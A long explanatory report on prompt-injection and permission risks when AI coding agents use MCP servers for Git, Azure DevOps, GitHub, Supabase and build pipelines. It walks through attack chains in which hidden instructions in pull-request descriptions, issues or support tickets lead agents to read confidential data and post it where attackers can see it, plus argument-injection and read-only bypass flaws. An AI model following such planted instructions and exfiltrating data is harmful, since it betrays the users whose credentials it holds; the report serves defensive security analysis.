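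The prompt also depends on the developer's attention. In a post about its design, Visual Studio Code (2021) acknowledged complaints that the trust dialog was large and kept appearing. The designers had first tried a less intrusive notice. In its summary of the June 2026 releases, GitHub (2026) announced that new folders now open in Restricted Mode with a banner instead of the dialog, so developers can browse a folder safely and trust it later. They still have to trust the folder before they can use an agent there.

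The editor would have to check the edit itself to catch the change in the bug-report example. VS Code's confirmation for sensitive files does this when the agent uses the built-in editing tool, because the editor can then identify the change as the agent's. An agent can also change files by running terminal commands. VS Code's list of the agent's edits doesn't include those changes, so its guidance for developers is to review them separately.

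## A version-control program behind an agent interface: the Git MCP server

Git is a program that records changes to a project's files, and most software developers use it daily. It stores the files and their history in a repository. Developers usually control Git by typing commands, for example to compare two versions of a file or save a new one.

A developer can change what these commands do by adding options, which begin with a dash, and some options make a command write to a file. Each repository also has its own configuration, which can name other programs for Git to start. Neither feature gives a person at a terminal any new power, because that person could write the file or start the program without Git. But when an agent operates Git, a stranger whose text the agent has read may be able to use both features.

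### What Git expects of its user

In 2022, Git's developers had not settled whom the program should trust. In *What is Git's Security Boundary?*, Stolee (2022) put two views to his colleagues. The first was that Git must withstand attacks from other machines but can treat data already on the user's disk as coming from "trusted" people. The second was that Git should also protect users from a hostile repository on their own disk, because they expect it to be about as safe as a text editor.

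Stolee called the ability to run outside programs a "key extensibility feature", since projects need different editors, checks and login helpers. He also worried that Git would always have security risks as long as a repository's own data could choose those programs. He proposed letting Git run only programs approved outside the repository, but expected this to break existing setups. Stolee said the idea got "zero traction", according to meeting notes that Blau sent to the developers' mailing list.

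Git therefore still depends on users being careful. Its manual advises against running most commands in an untrusted `.git` directory, the folder that holds a repository's configuration. Downloading a project with `git clone` is safer because it doesn't copy that configuration.

People could exploit this trust long before agents existed. In *Security of .git/config and .git/hooks*, Nieder (2017) imagined a user of a shared computer who asks an administrator to look into a problem with a repository. When the administrator runs a routine Git command, Git uses the administrator's rights to run a program that the user named in the repository's configuration. GitHub's *Git security vulnerability announced* (2022) described a related attack, in which one user plants a configuration in a shared folder above the folder where another user works.

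By default, Git now refuses to read the configuration of a repository that another user owns. This check relies on the identity assumption, because it treats whatever the user's account owns as the user's choice. A repository that an agent creates under that account passes the check, even if a stranger's text prompted the agent to create it.

Git's developers also knew that programs pass on values from other people. For example, a website might run Git to show the history of whichever branch (a separate line of work) a visitor names. If the visitor enters text that begins with a dash, Git may read it as an option, which is called argument injection. King (2019), in *--end-of-options marker*, noted that this was hard to avoid in scripts and introduced a marker that tells Git no more options follow. As with the MarkItDown library, the programmer who calls Git has to take the precaution.

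### Three flaws in the reference server

Anthropic's reference Git server, mcp-server-git, lets agents use Git through MCP. In January 2026, the security company Cyata disclosed three flaws in it. According to Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*, an attacker could exploit them through prompt injection. Cyata does not report how often a model would follow the injected text.

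**Creating a repository anywhere (CVE-2025-68143).** MITRE's *mcp-server-git's unrestricted git_init tool allows repository creation at arbitrary filesystem locations* (2025) records that the server's `git_init` function created a repository in any folder the server could access. On the command line this is harmless, because the person who creates the repository has chosen the folder and can already read what is in it. Git's `init` command relies on the argument assumption for the choice of folder, and so did the server. Once a folder was a repository, the server's other functions could work on it. Cyata found that an agent could use them to read private files, such as login keys, into the model's context, although the attacker would still need a way to get the contents out.

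The maintainers removed the function in version 2025.9.25 because they intend the server only for existing repositories. Removing it also avoided the risk of an incorrect path check. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had listed no exploitation of this flaw as of 18 December 2025, according to MITRE's record.

**Values that Git could read as options (CVE-2025-68144).** The functions for comparing versions and switching branches passed the model's values to Git unchecked. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1622* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, explains that an attacker could supply an option in place of a branch name and overwrite a file. Git relies on the argument assumption here too, since a person who types an option at a terminal normally means to use it. The result resembles the accident with Hardy's compiler, except that the misused field was meant for a branch or commit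 (a saved version) rather than a file name.

The corrected server rejects values that begin with a dash, then checks that the value refers to an existing version in the repository. The second check is stronger because it defines what a valid value is instead of looking for one known kind of bad value.

**The server didn't enforce its repository limit (CVE-2025-68145).** The server's owner could restrict it to one repository with the `--repository` setting. But the model also supplied a repository path with each call, and the server never checked that path against the setting, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025). On the command line, Git opens any repository that the user names and the user's account can access. This relies on the identity assumption that the account's owner chose the repository. The server behaved the same way even when its owner had set a narrower limit, so this was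 an ordinary bug, unlike MarkItDown's documented behaviour of opening any address.

The server now checks the path on every call. It also follows symbolic links (entries that redirect to another location) to make sure that a link inside the permitted repository doesn't lead outside it. The Hacker News' *Three Flaws in Anthropic MCP Git Server* (2026) gives 2025.12.18 as the version that fixed this flaw and the argument injection.

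Cyata reported the missing path checks in June 2025, and Anthropic marked the report "informative" the next day instead of accepting it. Anthropic reopened the case in July, after Cyata showed that the server could overwrite files and help run an attacker's program, and accepted the report in September. Cyata's account doesn't include Anthropic's reasons.

OSV's *GHSA-vjqx-cfc4-9h6v* (2026) describes a fourth flaw. The server's `git_add` tool, which selects files for the next saved version, accepted files from outside the repository. Git's own command refuses such files, but the server used a programming library that didn't make the same check. The maintainers fixed the flaw by switching to Git's command. Developers who wrap an older program can therefore also lose protections it already had.

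### Example software that people install

The maintainers describe the servers in Model Context Protocol's repository as educational examples, "not as production-ready solutions", and the project's *Security Policy* excludes the repository from vulnerability reporting. But in Techzine's *Multiple vulnerabilities found in Anthropic's Git MCP server*, Shahar Tal, Cyata's chief executive, called this one the "canonical" Git server. Its README gives installation instructions for popular applications, so the maintainers can expect people to use it for real work.

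The latest README for Model Context Protocol's *mcp-server-git* calls the `--repository` setting "the only confinement the server offers" and tells owners to use it whenever the agent handles content they don't fully trust. Without it, the server can read and change any repository it can access. But the README's sample configurations for the editor Zed and its basic one for VS Code leave the setting out, so a developer who copies one of these gets an unrestricted server.

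### Why two servers were more dangerous than one

Cyata's most serious result, running a program of the attacker's choice, required a second tool that could write files, such as Anthropic's filesystem server. Git runs programs named in a repository's configuration, but the Git server had no function for writing that configuration. An agent with both servers could write the configuration through the filesystem server, which had no function for starting programs, and then use the Git server to make Git run the program it named. The Git server's repository-creation function made this easier, because the agent didn't need to find a suitable repository first.

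A reviewer who examined each server separately could easily have missed this. The filesystem server might write only to folders its owner had permitted, and the Git call that started the program could look routine. Like the editor settings in Marzouk's attacks, the saved file was dangerous because of what another program did with it.

Running a program depended on the second tool, so Cyata's statement that its findings "work on any configuration out of the box" can't apply to that. But Cyata says most coding setups included such a tool, either the filesystem server or an editor's own file-writing function, though some have since become more restricted.

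Removing `git_init` closed the route that Cyata demonstrated. But if a file-writing tool can change an existing repository's configuration, it can still influence which programs Git runs there. Checking the arguments of the Git call won't catch this, because they can all be valid. The owner can keep the file-writing tool out of the `.git` directory, or avoid giving the same agent both that tool and the Git server. Cyata advises owners to review which servers run together and, according to Petri, also advises auditing an agent's permissions as a whole.

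### Why a command's name is a poor guide to its effect

Developers who decide which commands an agent may run without asking are likely to go by the commands' names, but commands that sound as if they only read files can do more. Git's diff command, which compares versions, has an option that can write the comparison over another file. Sonar, a company that makes code-analysis software, showed that Git's status command can start a program when run in an untrusted folder. Some terminal add-ons run similar Git commands automatically, so a developer may trigger the program without typing a Git command.

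Git's developers recognised this problem with names. In the meeting notes, Nieder observes that users know that `make`, a program for building software, might run any command, but don't expect the same of Git when they are only browsing code.

What a Git command does depends on its options and the repository's configuration. A rule that lets an agent run `git diff` because "it only reads" is therefore unsafe unless something else controls both.

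### Free-form commands and narrow functions

One way to give an agent access to Git is to let it write whole commands and pass them to the shell, the program that interprets what people type at a terminal. The agent can then do anything its user could do at the terminal, and so can an outsider who influences the agent.

A server can expose the shell even if its developer wants it to run only Git. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Cyanheads/Git-Mcp-Server package* describes a 2025 flaw in git-mcp-server, a product by a different developer. The server inserted unchecked values into shell commands. Some punctuation can begin a new command in the shell, so a value intended for Git could start an unrelated program.

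Anthropic's reference server instead offers a few functions with typed arguments, which each accept only a certain kind of value, such as text or a number. To compare versions, the model supplies a repository path, a branch or commit, and the number of surrounding lines to show, and the server builds the command. This prevents the model from choosing an arbitrary program or adding its own arguments.

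The reference server already used typed arguments when Cyata found the argument injection, so types alone are not enough. The branch argument had the type "string", which accepts any text, including text that Git treats as an option. The argument became safe only when the server required it to name an existing version.

Other developers have made the same mistake. OSV's *CVE-2026-85626* (2026) reports that three functions in git-mcp-server accepted Git options in place of a version name, which let an attacker write files outside the repository. Petri suggests that other servers may have copied flaws from Anthropic's, but this case doesn't prove it, because anyone who passes outside values to Git can make the mistake independently.

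Narrow functions are also less useful. The twelve functions listed in PyPI's *mcp-server-git* let an agent save changes locally, but not send them to a shared repository, fetch a colleague's changes or merge two branches. releasealert.dev's *cyanheads/git-mcp-server* lists all three among another server's features. The reference server's functions are also more limited than Git's own commands. Git's command-line guide shows how to compare two releases in only two chosen parts of a project, but the server's comparison function accepts only one version to compare against and has no argument for selecting files or folders.

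Some developers choose these limits for safety. The MCP server for the tool mkit follows the Git server's design and, according to its documentation on docs.rs, leaves out network operations, changes to a project's history and commands that destroy unsaved work. It also never uses the option to force an action, so mkit's own protections against data loss remain in effect.

These limits matter little if the missing operations are ones a developer would rather do personally, such as publishing code. But if the agent needs those operations throughout its work, the developer may also give it a terminal, where an outsider who influences the agent can use Git without going through the server's checks.

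## A code-hosting service that acts on the reviewer's credentials: Azure DevOps and GitHub

Git itself has no user accounts. Companies usually share their repositories through hosting services such as GitHub or Microsoft's Azure DevOps, which add accounts and check every request against them. People also discuss the code on these services. They report bugs in issues, and a developer who wants to change the code opens a pull request, which presents the change with a description so that a colleague can review it.

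A hosting service stores confidential code alongside text from people who aren't allowed to see that code. An agent may read this text while using the credentials of someone with access to the code.

### How the service authorises a request

When a program requests a file from a hosting service, it sends a token, a string of characters that the service issued to a particular user. The service returns the file if that user is allowed to read it and the token has no narrower limits that rule it out. Suppose a contractor can open only a company's website project, while the employee who reviews the contractor's work can also open the payroll project. A request for a payroll file fails with the contractor's token and succeeds with the reviewer's, as the company intends.

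An MCP server doesn't change this procedure. It turns the agent's tool call into an ordinary request and attaches the reviewer's token, so the service applies the reviewer's rights to whatever the agent requests. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* likewise explains that an agent can access private data because it works on the user's account.

Farhan Shahnewaz, an engineer at Microsoft, considers this an advantage. According to InfoQ's *Azure DevOps Remote MCP Server Reaches GA* (2026), he argues that with the hosted version of Microsoft's server, the assistant inherits exactly the developer's permissions. This prevents the assistant from having more power than its user, as can happen when a company gives an agent an administrator's key. But it also builds in the identity assumption by treating every request within the developer's permissions as one the developer wanted.

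### A review that reached into another project

In July 2026, Manifold Security published a demonstration of an attack on Microsoft's Azure DevOps MCP server. According to The Hacker News, a contributor to one project opened an ordinary-looking pull request with an instruction hidden in its description. When a reviewer asked an agent to review the pull request, the agent started a pipeline (an automated sequence that builds or tests software) in a different project and read a confidential wiki page that the contributor couldn't open. It then posted the page as a comment on the pull request, where the contributor could read it.

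The access check was correct each time. The reviewer had the right to start that pipeline, read that page and comment on that pull request, and nobody had stolen the token. But the reviewer had asked only for a review, so the token no longer showed what the reviewer wanted. Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, notes that this is why the activity looked authorised.

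The attack required the reviewer's token to cover projects that were closed to the contributor. Manifold considers this normal, since reviewers are often more senior than the people whose work they check. The agent also needed permission to run its tools without asking. Manifold reproduced the attack on a local build of version 2.7.0 of the server with two agents, Copilot CLI and Claude Code, so a quirk of one agent is unlikely to explain it. Neither The Hacker News nor Underhill reports how often the attack succeeded.

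Confirmation prompts would have given the reviewer a chance to notice a pipeline starting in an unrelated project. The final step, posting a comment, would have been harder to catch because code-review agents often post comments. The reviewer would have had to read this comment before approving it. Manifold also expects more teams to start reviews automatically, with nobody present to approve anything.

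### What the reviewer sees and what the model receives

Descriptions in Azure DevOps may contain HTML comments, which are notes in a page's source that browsers don't display. They have legitimate uses, such as explaining how to fill in a template. The service's API returns the description exactly as its author typed it, including the comments, and the MCP server gives that version to the model. The agent therefore reads text that its user can't see on the page.

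Microsoft told The Hacker News that the attacker must already have write access to a project and that a second user must run an AI tool on the content. The need for write access rules out complete strangers, but a contractor or someone who had taken over an employee's account could still carry out the attack. Companies create separate projects partly to limit what such people can reach.

Microsoft also advised customers to "review proposed changes before asking an AI tool to act on them". This advice relies on the attention assumption, but even a careful reviewer who read every word on the page wouldn't see the comment.

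Microsoft described the behaviour as "a known class of AI risk". Now-deprecated guidance on this server from Defra, the UK's environment department, also warned that malicious content in a work item could subvert an agent's instructions. In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported finding an instruction in an HTML comment in a GitHub issue. Its researchers believed that someone was using a copy of a well-known project to test which instructions worked, possibly before disclosing them. The report shows interest in the technique outside Manifold, but not an attack on a real victim.

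The server could remove HTML comments before passing a description to the model. The reviewer and the agent would then read closer to the same text, which would make Microsoft's advice more useful. But an attacker can also put an instruction in plain view and rely on the user not to read it. People often ask an agent to summarise a long discussion to avoid reading it themselves.

### Spotlighting, and the tool that lacked it

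Microsoft had already added spotlighting to the server, a defence that marks outside text so that a model can tell it from the instructions it should follow. A shared function does this by placing delimiters around the text. Manifold found that the tools for wiki pages and build logs used this function, but the tool that returns a pull request did not. The Hacker News confirmed that the gap was still in the source code on 21 July 2026.

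The omission mattered because the description is written by the contributor whose work the review is meant to check. The markers around the wiki page didn't help in Manifold's attack because that page contained the company's secret, not the attacker's instruction, and labelling it as outside text doesn't stop an agent from copying it somewhere else.

Neither The Hacker News nor Underhill reports a test with markers around the description, so it isn't clear whether the markers would have stopped the attack. The model would still have read the instruction and could have followed it, and the service would have accepted the resulting calls. Both accounts say that spotlighting makes prompt injection harder but doesn't eliminate it, and David C takes the same view of such labels.

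The server's programmers also had to add spotlighting to each tool separately, so forgetting one tool left an opening for prompt injection. A safer design would mark all returned text by default and require programmers to justify any exception. A missing marker would then be a deliberate choice that a colleague could question, though the markers themselves would be no more effective.

Microsoft didn't say whether it would change the code. On 21 July there was no fixed release and no CVE number, and the latest version, 2.8.0, dated from 24 June. Microsoft's *Azure DevOps Remote MCP Server is generally available* (2026), published on 5 August, announces that the company has reorganised the local server's tools to match the hosted version. It mentions neither Manifold's finding nor spotlighting, so it doesn't show whether the reorganisation fixed the problem.

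The hosted version may have the same flaw. Manifold told The Hacker News that the cause lies "in the server's code, not the transport", but it tested only the local server. Users of the hosted version sign in through Entra, Microsoft's identity service, so they don't need to keep a token in a configuration file where someone could steal it. This may not prevent Manifold's attack, which didn't require a stolen token.

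In April, Microsoft (2026) had described another safety measure for the hosted server, labels that mark tools as read-only or destructive. These might make an agent more careful before deleting something. But reading a wiki page is read-only and posting a comment destroys nothing, so accurate labels would not have revealed the leak.

### A public issue and a private repository

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated a similar attack 14 months earlier, using GitHub's own MCP server. The user in the demonstration had a public repository for a simple game and several private ones, and the agent could access them all. The researchers put an instruction in an issue on the public repository, where anyone with a GitHub account could have done the same. They then asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the repository's open issues.

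The agent followed the instruction, read the private repositories and opened a pull request on the public one that disclosed what it had found, including the name of a private project, the user's plan to move to South America and their salary. The access check again worked correctly, because the account's owner was allowed to read the private repositories and to publish in the public one.

This attacker needed no existing access to the user's projects, unlike the contributor in Manifold's demonstration. Both collected the stolen information where they had left the instruction. People use hosting services to exchange text, so an agent that can reply there can leak a secret without an email tool.

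In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison calls the GitHub case an example of the "lethal trifecta", his term for an agent having access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft but not every kind of misuse, since an agent can start another team's pipeline without sending any data out.

By default, Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each tool call. Invariant Labs reports, without figures, that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* notes that developers can avoid the attack if they check and approve the agent's actions carefully.

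The researchers concluded that the server's code was not at fault and that GitHub could not solve the problem alone by changing that code. A server's maker cannot guarantee that a model will ignore an instruction in an issue, but can reduce the damage by limiting what the agent can reach afterwards, as the Git server's `--repository` setting does.

Microsoft, which owns GitHub, has repaired a related flaw in Codespaces, GitHub's online development environment. The Hacker News' *RoguePilot Flaw in GitHub Codespaces Enabled Copilot to Leak GITHUB_TOKEN* (2026) explains that when a user opened a codespace from an issue, Copilot automatically received the issue's description as a prompt. An HTML comment in the description could make Copilot send an access token to an attacker, using the same schema downloads that Marzouk exploited. With the token, the attacker could act without the agent. The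 repair was to Codespaces, not to the MCP server that Invariant Labs tested.

Improvements to GitHub's MCP server also benefit only the people who run it. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) describes a session in which a coding agent chose an older server by Anthropic over GitHub's. Anthropic's server is archived and will receive no more security updates. Glow Labs, which found the session, looked only at cases where an agent had installed or suggested an outdated server, so its research doesn't show how common this is. The old GitHub package still had 185,239 downloads in one week, though far fewer people may use it, because automated systems can download a package repeatedly.

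### Would a narrower token have been enough?

In *GitHub MCP exploited*, an online discussion of the GitHub case, a commenter called losvedir questioned whether this was much of an attack. The commenter argued that anyone who gives a model a credential should expect the model to be able to do whatever the credential allows. GitHub lets users create a token that covers a single repository, so on this view the mistake was issuing a broader one.

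A narrower token would have stopped both leaks. In the GitHub case, an agent with access only to the game's repository would have had nothing private to read. In Manifold's case, an agent confined to the project under review could not have started the other project's pipeline or opened its wiki. The hosting service enforces these limits, so they hold even if the model follows the instruction and the user isn't watching. The Hacker News also recommends narrower tokens, and advises against giving pipeline and wiki tools to an agent that only reviews code.

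A token restricted to one project doesn't protect against misuse inside that project. In April, Microsoft added tools to its hosted server, including one for voting on pull requests. If a reviewer's agent has this tool, an attacker could use a hidden instruction to get it to approve the attacker's own change, though neither demonstration tried this. The token would allow the vote because the reviewer needs the right to vote in that project.

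A narrow token also works best when private material and outsiders' text are in different places. A post on Cursor's user forum, also called *GitHub MCP Exploited*, points out that email, calendar and customer-management tools have the same weakness as the GitHub server. An inbox contains both strangers' messages and confidential ones, and a token for that inbox covers them all.

Some legitimate work requires access to several projects. A developer who changes a shared library has to find the programs that use it, and someone investigating a failed build may have to trace the fault to another team's code. A reviewer might want to compare a change with a specification on another project's wiki, which requires the same kind of access as the leak in Manifold's demonstration. Users could create a new token for each task, but they would have to predict what access the agent will need before it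 starts.

Invariant Labs similarly objects that token permissions are often too rigid, and proposes a rule limiting an agent to one repository per session. The user keeps a broad token, and the agent's first call sets which repository it may use. The user's request normally determines the repository before the agent has read any outside text, so an instruction in an issue comes too late to change it. The company offers software to enforce the rule and describes it as preserving "full functionality within authorized boundaries". But an agent under this rule couldn't trace a fault from one repository to another.

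Hosting services could support a more flexible limit because they already record who wrote each issue and pull request and what that person may access. Under the rule that David C passes on from Willison and Bista, an agent that had read the contractor's description could then open only what the contractor can open. Manifold's attack would fail at the other project's pipeline. The reviewer's agent could still work across projects when it hadn't read an outsider's text, but it couldn't compare the contractor's change with a confidential specification.

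The service can't currently apply this rule because the agent's request carries the reviewer's token and no record of what the agent has read. A token that named both the user and the agent would identify the request as the agent's, but it wouldn't show that the agent had just read the contractor's pull request.

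## A database key meant for administrators: the Supabase case

A database can check access to each row of a table, so thousands of customers can share one table without seeing each other's records. Databases also provide administrative roles for trusted programs that need to skip this check. In mid-2025, researchers at General Analysis showed how a customer could exploit such a role by writing a support ticket.

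### Who can read which row

Supabase provides websites and apps with databases that run on PostgreSQL, an open-source database program with a feature called row-level security. As PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* explains, a table's owner writes a policy, a condition such as "the name in this row matches the current user". When someone runs a query, the database tests each row against the condition and leaves out the rows that fail. If the owner turns the feature on but writes no policy, ordinary users see no rows.

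Suppose a company's support system has two tables. One contains messages between customers and staff. The other contains integration tokens, the credentials the company's software uses to connect to other services.

| Who is asking | Messages | Integration tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A customer | Only those in the customer's own tickets | None |
| A support worker | All | None |
| The administrative role | All | All |

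The administrative role exists because some work requires access to every row. A program that calculates all customers' bills can't work if it sees only one customer's data. PostgreSQL's documentation warns that it would be disastrous if row-level security silently omitted records from a backup. The database therefore lets certain roles bypass the policies.

Supabase calls its administrative role `service_role`, and a program uses it by presenting a secret key. Supabase's *API keys* page recommends the key for servers and back-office tools that run their own authorisation checks first. The key identifies an application rather than a person, and the database treats a request that carries it as already approved by trusted code.

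### From a support ticket to the token table

General Analysis built its demonstration around a support system like this one. *When AI Has Root*, by Pomerium, a company that sells access controls for MCP servers, describes each party's permissions. The customer could only create tickets and messages. The support worker could read and answer tickets but had no access to the tokens.

The customer submitted a ticket containing an instruction for the developer's assistant, and the application stored it like any other message. Nothing had gone wrong yet, because the customer was allowed to write to that table and the database didn't run the text as a command. But the design relied on any later reader treating the message as a customer's words.

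The attack worked because a developer with much wider access than a support worker read the ticket. A support worker who opened it would have seen a strange message and could not have obeyed it. An agent limited to the support worker's role would also have failed, because that role couldn't read the tokens.

The developer asked Cursor, the code editor, to show the latest open ticket. Its agent connected to the database through Supabase's MCP server with `service_role`, the administrative key. The identity assumption failed because no code checked the agent's requests before they reached the database with that key. The place assumption also failed because the agent was reading a stranger's text, even though the key was still on a machine that the company trusted.

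The agent followed the instruction and ran two database queries. The first read every row of the token table. Supabase's query tool accepts any SQL command, so it relies on the argument assumption that whoever writes the command has no reason to abuse it. The second query added the tokens to the ticket as a new message, which the website then showed to the customer like any other reply. This relied on the identity assumption again, because the website treated a message in the ticket as one the staff had decided to send.

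The attack works only if the developer approves tool calls without reading them or has turned off the approval prompts. Cursor normally asks the user to approve each call, and a developer who read the second query would have seen that it copied credentials into a customer's ticket.

Willison (2025) observes in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* that this one server supplied all three parts of his lethal trifecta. A single server was also enough in the GitHub demonstration. In the Supabase case, the same query tool handled both reading and publishing, so the agent didn't need a separate tool for each.

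### Did the attack bypass row-level security?

Supabase replied in September 2025 with *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers*. It denied that MCP bypasses row-level security, which it said remained "fully enforced", but acknowledged that the server in the demonstration had higher privileges. Pomerium says the agent bypassed row-level security entirely.

The two accounts differ mainly over the meaning of "bypass". General Analysis didn't find a way to defeat a policy. The database behaved as documented, and a customer who connected directly would still have seen only their own messages. But according to Supabase's own guide to its keys, policies never apply to a secret key, which is what the agent used, so it is misleading to say they were "fully enforced" for the agent's queries.

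Supabase also said no customer had reported a leak through MCP. General Analysis attacked a system it had built itself, so its result shows that the attack was possible but not how often it succeeds. On the technology forum Hacker News, a Supabase engineer with the username gregnr said the company had added defences a few weeks earlier and that the published attacks had stopped working. The engineer also complained that General Analysis had not followed Supabase's disclosure process or answered the company's messages.

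### What each measure stops

The defences gregnr described included warnings around query results that tell the model not to follow commands in the data. According to gregnr, they greatly reduced the chance of a successful attack, even with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a less capable model. The warnings address the step where the agent turns a customer's text into its next call, and if the model follows the text anyway, the rest of the attack can still proceed. Supabase calls the warnings "not foolproof" in its documentation, and it concluded in its September post that such guardrails are not enough by themselves.

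According to Supabase's README for the server, read-only mode runs queries as a database user that can't make changes, and disables other tools that make changes, such as those for creating projects or deploying code. In this mode, the agent in General Analysis's demonstration could have read the tokens but not written them into the ticket. Pomerium says this removes the attacker's way of getting data out.

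That is true only of the route through the database. The tokens would still enter the model's context, and the agent could send them out by email or in a web address, as in the MarkItDown example. Read-only mode can therefore stop an attacker from damaging data but still let them steal it, and Supabase says prompt injection remains its main concern in this mode.

Supabase also lets an owner limit the server to one project. This would not have stopped the attack in the demonstration, because the tickets and tokens were in the same database, but it keeps an attacker out of the owner's other projects. Another setting removes whole groups of tools. To stop this attack, the owner would have to remove the group containing the query tool, which is the main reason to connect an agent to a database.

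The README recommends read-only mode and limiting access to a single project, but the address in its sample configuration sets neither limit, so owners who copy it don't get them by default. Supabase's dashboard fills in both limits for users who generate the address there.

The company's firmest advice is never to connect an agent to production data, the live data of real customers. If the agent can reach only a development database of invented records, it has no customer secrets to disclose, even if it obeys a hostile message, the developer doesn't notice, and every other setting fails to stop it.

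A separate test database may still contain hostile instructions. If a company makes one by copying the live database and disguising names, the copy may keep the text of the tickets and any real credentials the company forgot to replace. Many of Supabase's customers have no separate database. The September post acknowledges that people who build software mainly by giving instructions to an AI often work directly on live data, and that "there are no security teams in vibe coding". A developer investigating a customer's complaint, as in the demonstration, also needs to see the real ticket.

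Critics on Hacker News wanted a different division. One commenter, tptacek, proposed that one model context should read tickets and another should issue database queries, with ordinary code between them to enforce rules. The customer's text would then reach the context that issues queries only if the code let it through. Tptacek noted that Cursor couldn't work this way because it had only one context.

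Tansive, an early-stage tool for restricting agents, divides access by role instead. In its example, an agent in a privileged role can read the tokens but not the tables containing users' data, so it can't read the customer's instruction there. Agents can still do both kinds of work, but in different roles. According to Tansive, this eliminates the risk of prompt injection for the privileged role, but that is true only if outsiders' text can't reach the agent another way, such as through a log or a web page.

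### Narrower permissions, but not yet narrower than the user

When it launched a hosted version of the server in October 2025, Supabase (2025) said users had to grant an agent all permissions or none, and promised finer control. In its May 2026 documentation, Supabase still told users who set up the connection manually to grant write access to every available category.

In August 2026, Kilic and gregnr announced in *Enterprise-managed auth for the Supabase MCP server* that companies could let employees connect through Claude with the role each already had in Supabase. Previously, only an organisation's owners could authorise the connection. This should mean fewer agents run with an owner's powers. An agent working for a read-only member can't write to the database, even if a ticket contains instructions to do so.

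But the developer in General Analysis's demonstration was allowed to see the tokens, so giving the agent exactly the developer's permissions would not stop that attack. Inherited permissions did not stop the one involving the reviewer in Azure DevOps either.

Supabase is also replacing its older administrative keys with new ones by the end of 2026. The new keys don't work in a web browser, which helps if a developer accidentally publishes one. They still map to `service_role` and skip every policy, so an agent that legitimately holds one has the same access as before.

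A separate server comes closer to restoring the check the agent skipped. Supabase's September post proposed a server that would use an application's existing permissions and row-level policies, and the README now lists a server for connecting an application's own users. If an agent reads tickets with the support worker's row-level permissions, its query for the tokens returns nothing. The customer's instruction could still make the agent misuse data the support worker can access, such as other customers' messages.

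### A read-only guard that needed the caller's cooperation

Supabase's read-only mode relies on the permissions of a database user. Anthropic's reference server for PostgreSQL instead relied on its own code, which started a read-only transaction (a group of operations that the database handles as one unit) before running the agent's query. PostgreSQL blocks changes inside such a transaction, but Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) found that the query could end the transaction and then make changes outside it.

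The guard worked only if the caller left it in place. This relied on the argument assumption, in a server meant to give a model limited access. Parameterised queries, the usual fix for SQL injection, don't directly apply here because the model writes the whole command. The corrected server accepts only one command per request, so a query can't end the transaction and then run another command.

Datadog recommends a database user with restricted privileges in any case, because such a user can't make a forbidden change even after the transaction ends. But the researchers found that a restricted user could still make other people's queries fail by changing a connection's settings, since the server reused its database connections. The corrected version of the server closes the connection after each call.

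A researcher had reported the main flaw in November 2024, eight days after the server's release, and Datadog found it independently in April 2025. Anthropic corrected the source code that May and archived the server the same day, but never published a corrected package. The flawed package was still downloaded about 21,000 times a week in August 2025.

Other developers have also had trouble enforcing read-only access in a server's own code. NVD's *CVE-2025-59333 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a server that failed to enforce its read-only mode. In September 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) disclosed that crafted content could get past the read-only check in Amazon's PostgreSQL server and run commands on the machine hosting the database, which is far worse than an unwanted change to a table. In another bulletin on the same server, AWS (2026) calls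 a database role with minimal privileges the strongest control, because the database then enforces the limit "regardless of what SQL reaches it".

A restricted role limits what the agent can read or change. It doesn't distinguish a legitimate query from one that a customer prompted, so the owner still has to decide which tables the agent needs while it is reading customers' text.

### Stored text and its later readers

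The form, database and website in General Analysis's demonstration all handled the ticket correctly: the form accepted it, the database stored it as data, and the website displayed it. Web developers have long had to stop browsers from running stored text as scripts, usually by changing the special characters that mark it as code. An instruction in plain English doesn't need those characters, so this precaution leaves it intact.

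The instruction was at worst an odd message to every earlier reader of that table. It became dangerous when the developer connected an agent that could act on it, even though nobody had changed the table, its policies or the message. The customer didn't have to be present then or know when it would happen.

The age of the data is therefore a poor guide to its safety. A company that connects an agent to its support history exposes the agent to everything customers have written there, perhaps over many years. Its staff may have checked those messages for abuse or fraud when they arrived, but had no reason to look for instructions to an agent that didn't yet exist.

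## Build pipelines that let an assistant read public issues: PromptPwnd and Cline

A build pipeline is a set of automated jobs that turn source code into finished software. One job may test each change, and another may package and publish the latest version every night. GitHub's pipeline service, GitHub Actions, starts jobs in response to events, such as a new pull request or issue. Some jobs hold secrets, including the tokens for publishing releases. Jobs can also save files in a shared store, called a cache, so that later jobs don't have to download the same components again.

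The customer's message in the Supabase demonstration did nothing until a developer's agent read it. In a pipeline, the effects can continue after the agent has finished, because other jobs use the files it leaves behind. This is probably how someone gained the means to publish an unauthorised version of Cline, a coding agent, in February 2026. Researchers had staged the attacks on Azure DevOps, GitHub and Supabase, but this release reached ordinary users.

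### Who decides what a pipeline runs

Open-source projects accept issues and proposed changes from anyone, so their pipelines need to ensure that only the maintainers, who run the project, decide what runs with its secrets. Apache, a foundation that supports open-source projects, explains in its security guidance how this works on GitHub. A job that starts when someone adds code directly to the repository can use secrets, and Apache rates the risk as low because only trusted people can do that. A job that starts when an outsider opens a pull request gets no secrets and can only read the repository.

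A new issue can also start a job that has access to secrets. This was reasonable while such jobs ran fixed scripts, for example to add a label, because the maintainers had written every command and the outsider supplied only text. The script still had to keep that text separate from the commands, as a parameterised query does.

The rule no longer holds when an assistant sorts incoming issues. The maintainers still write the job, but the model chooses the commands after reading what the outsider wrote. Passing the text separately doesn't help, because the model reads it anyway. The pipeline gives the job its secrets based on the identity assumption, treating whatever the job does as the maintainers' decision.

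### What Aikido found

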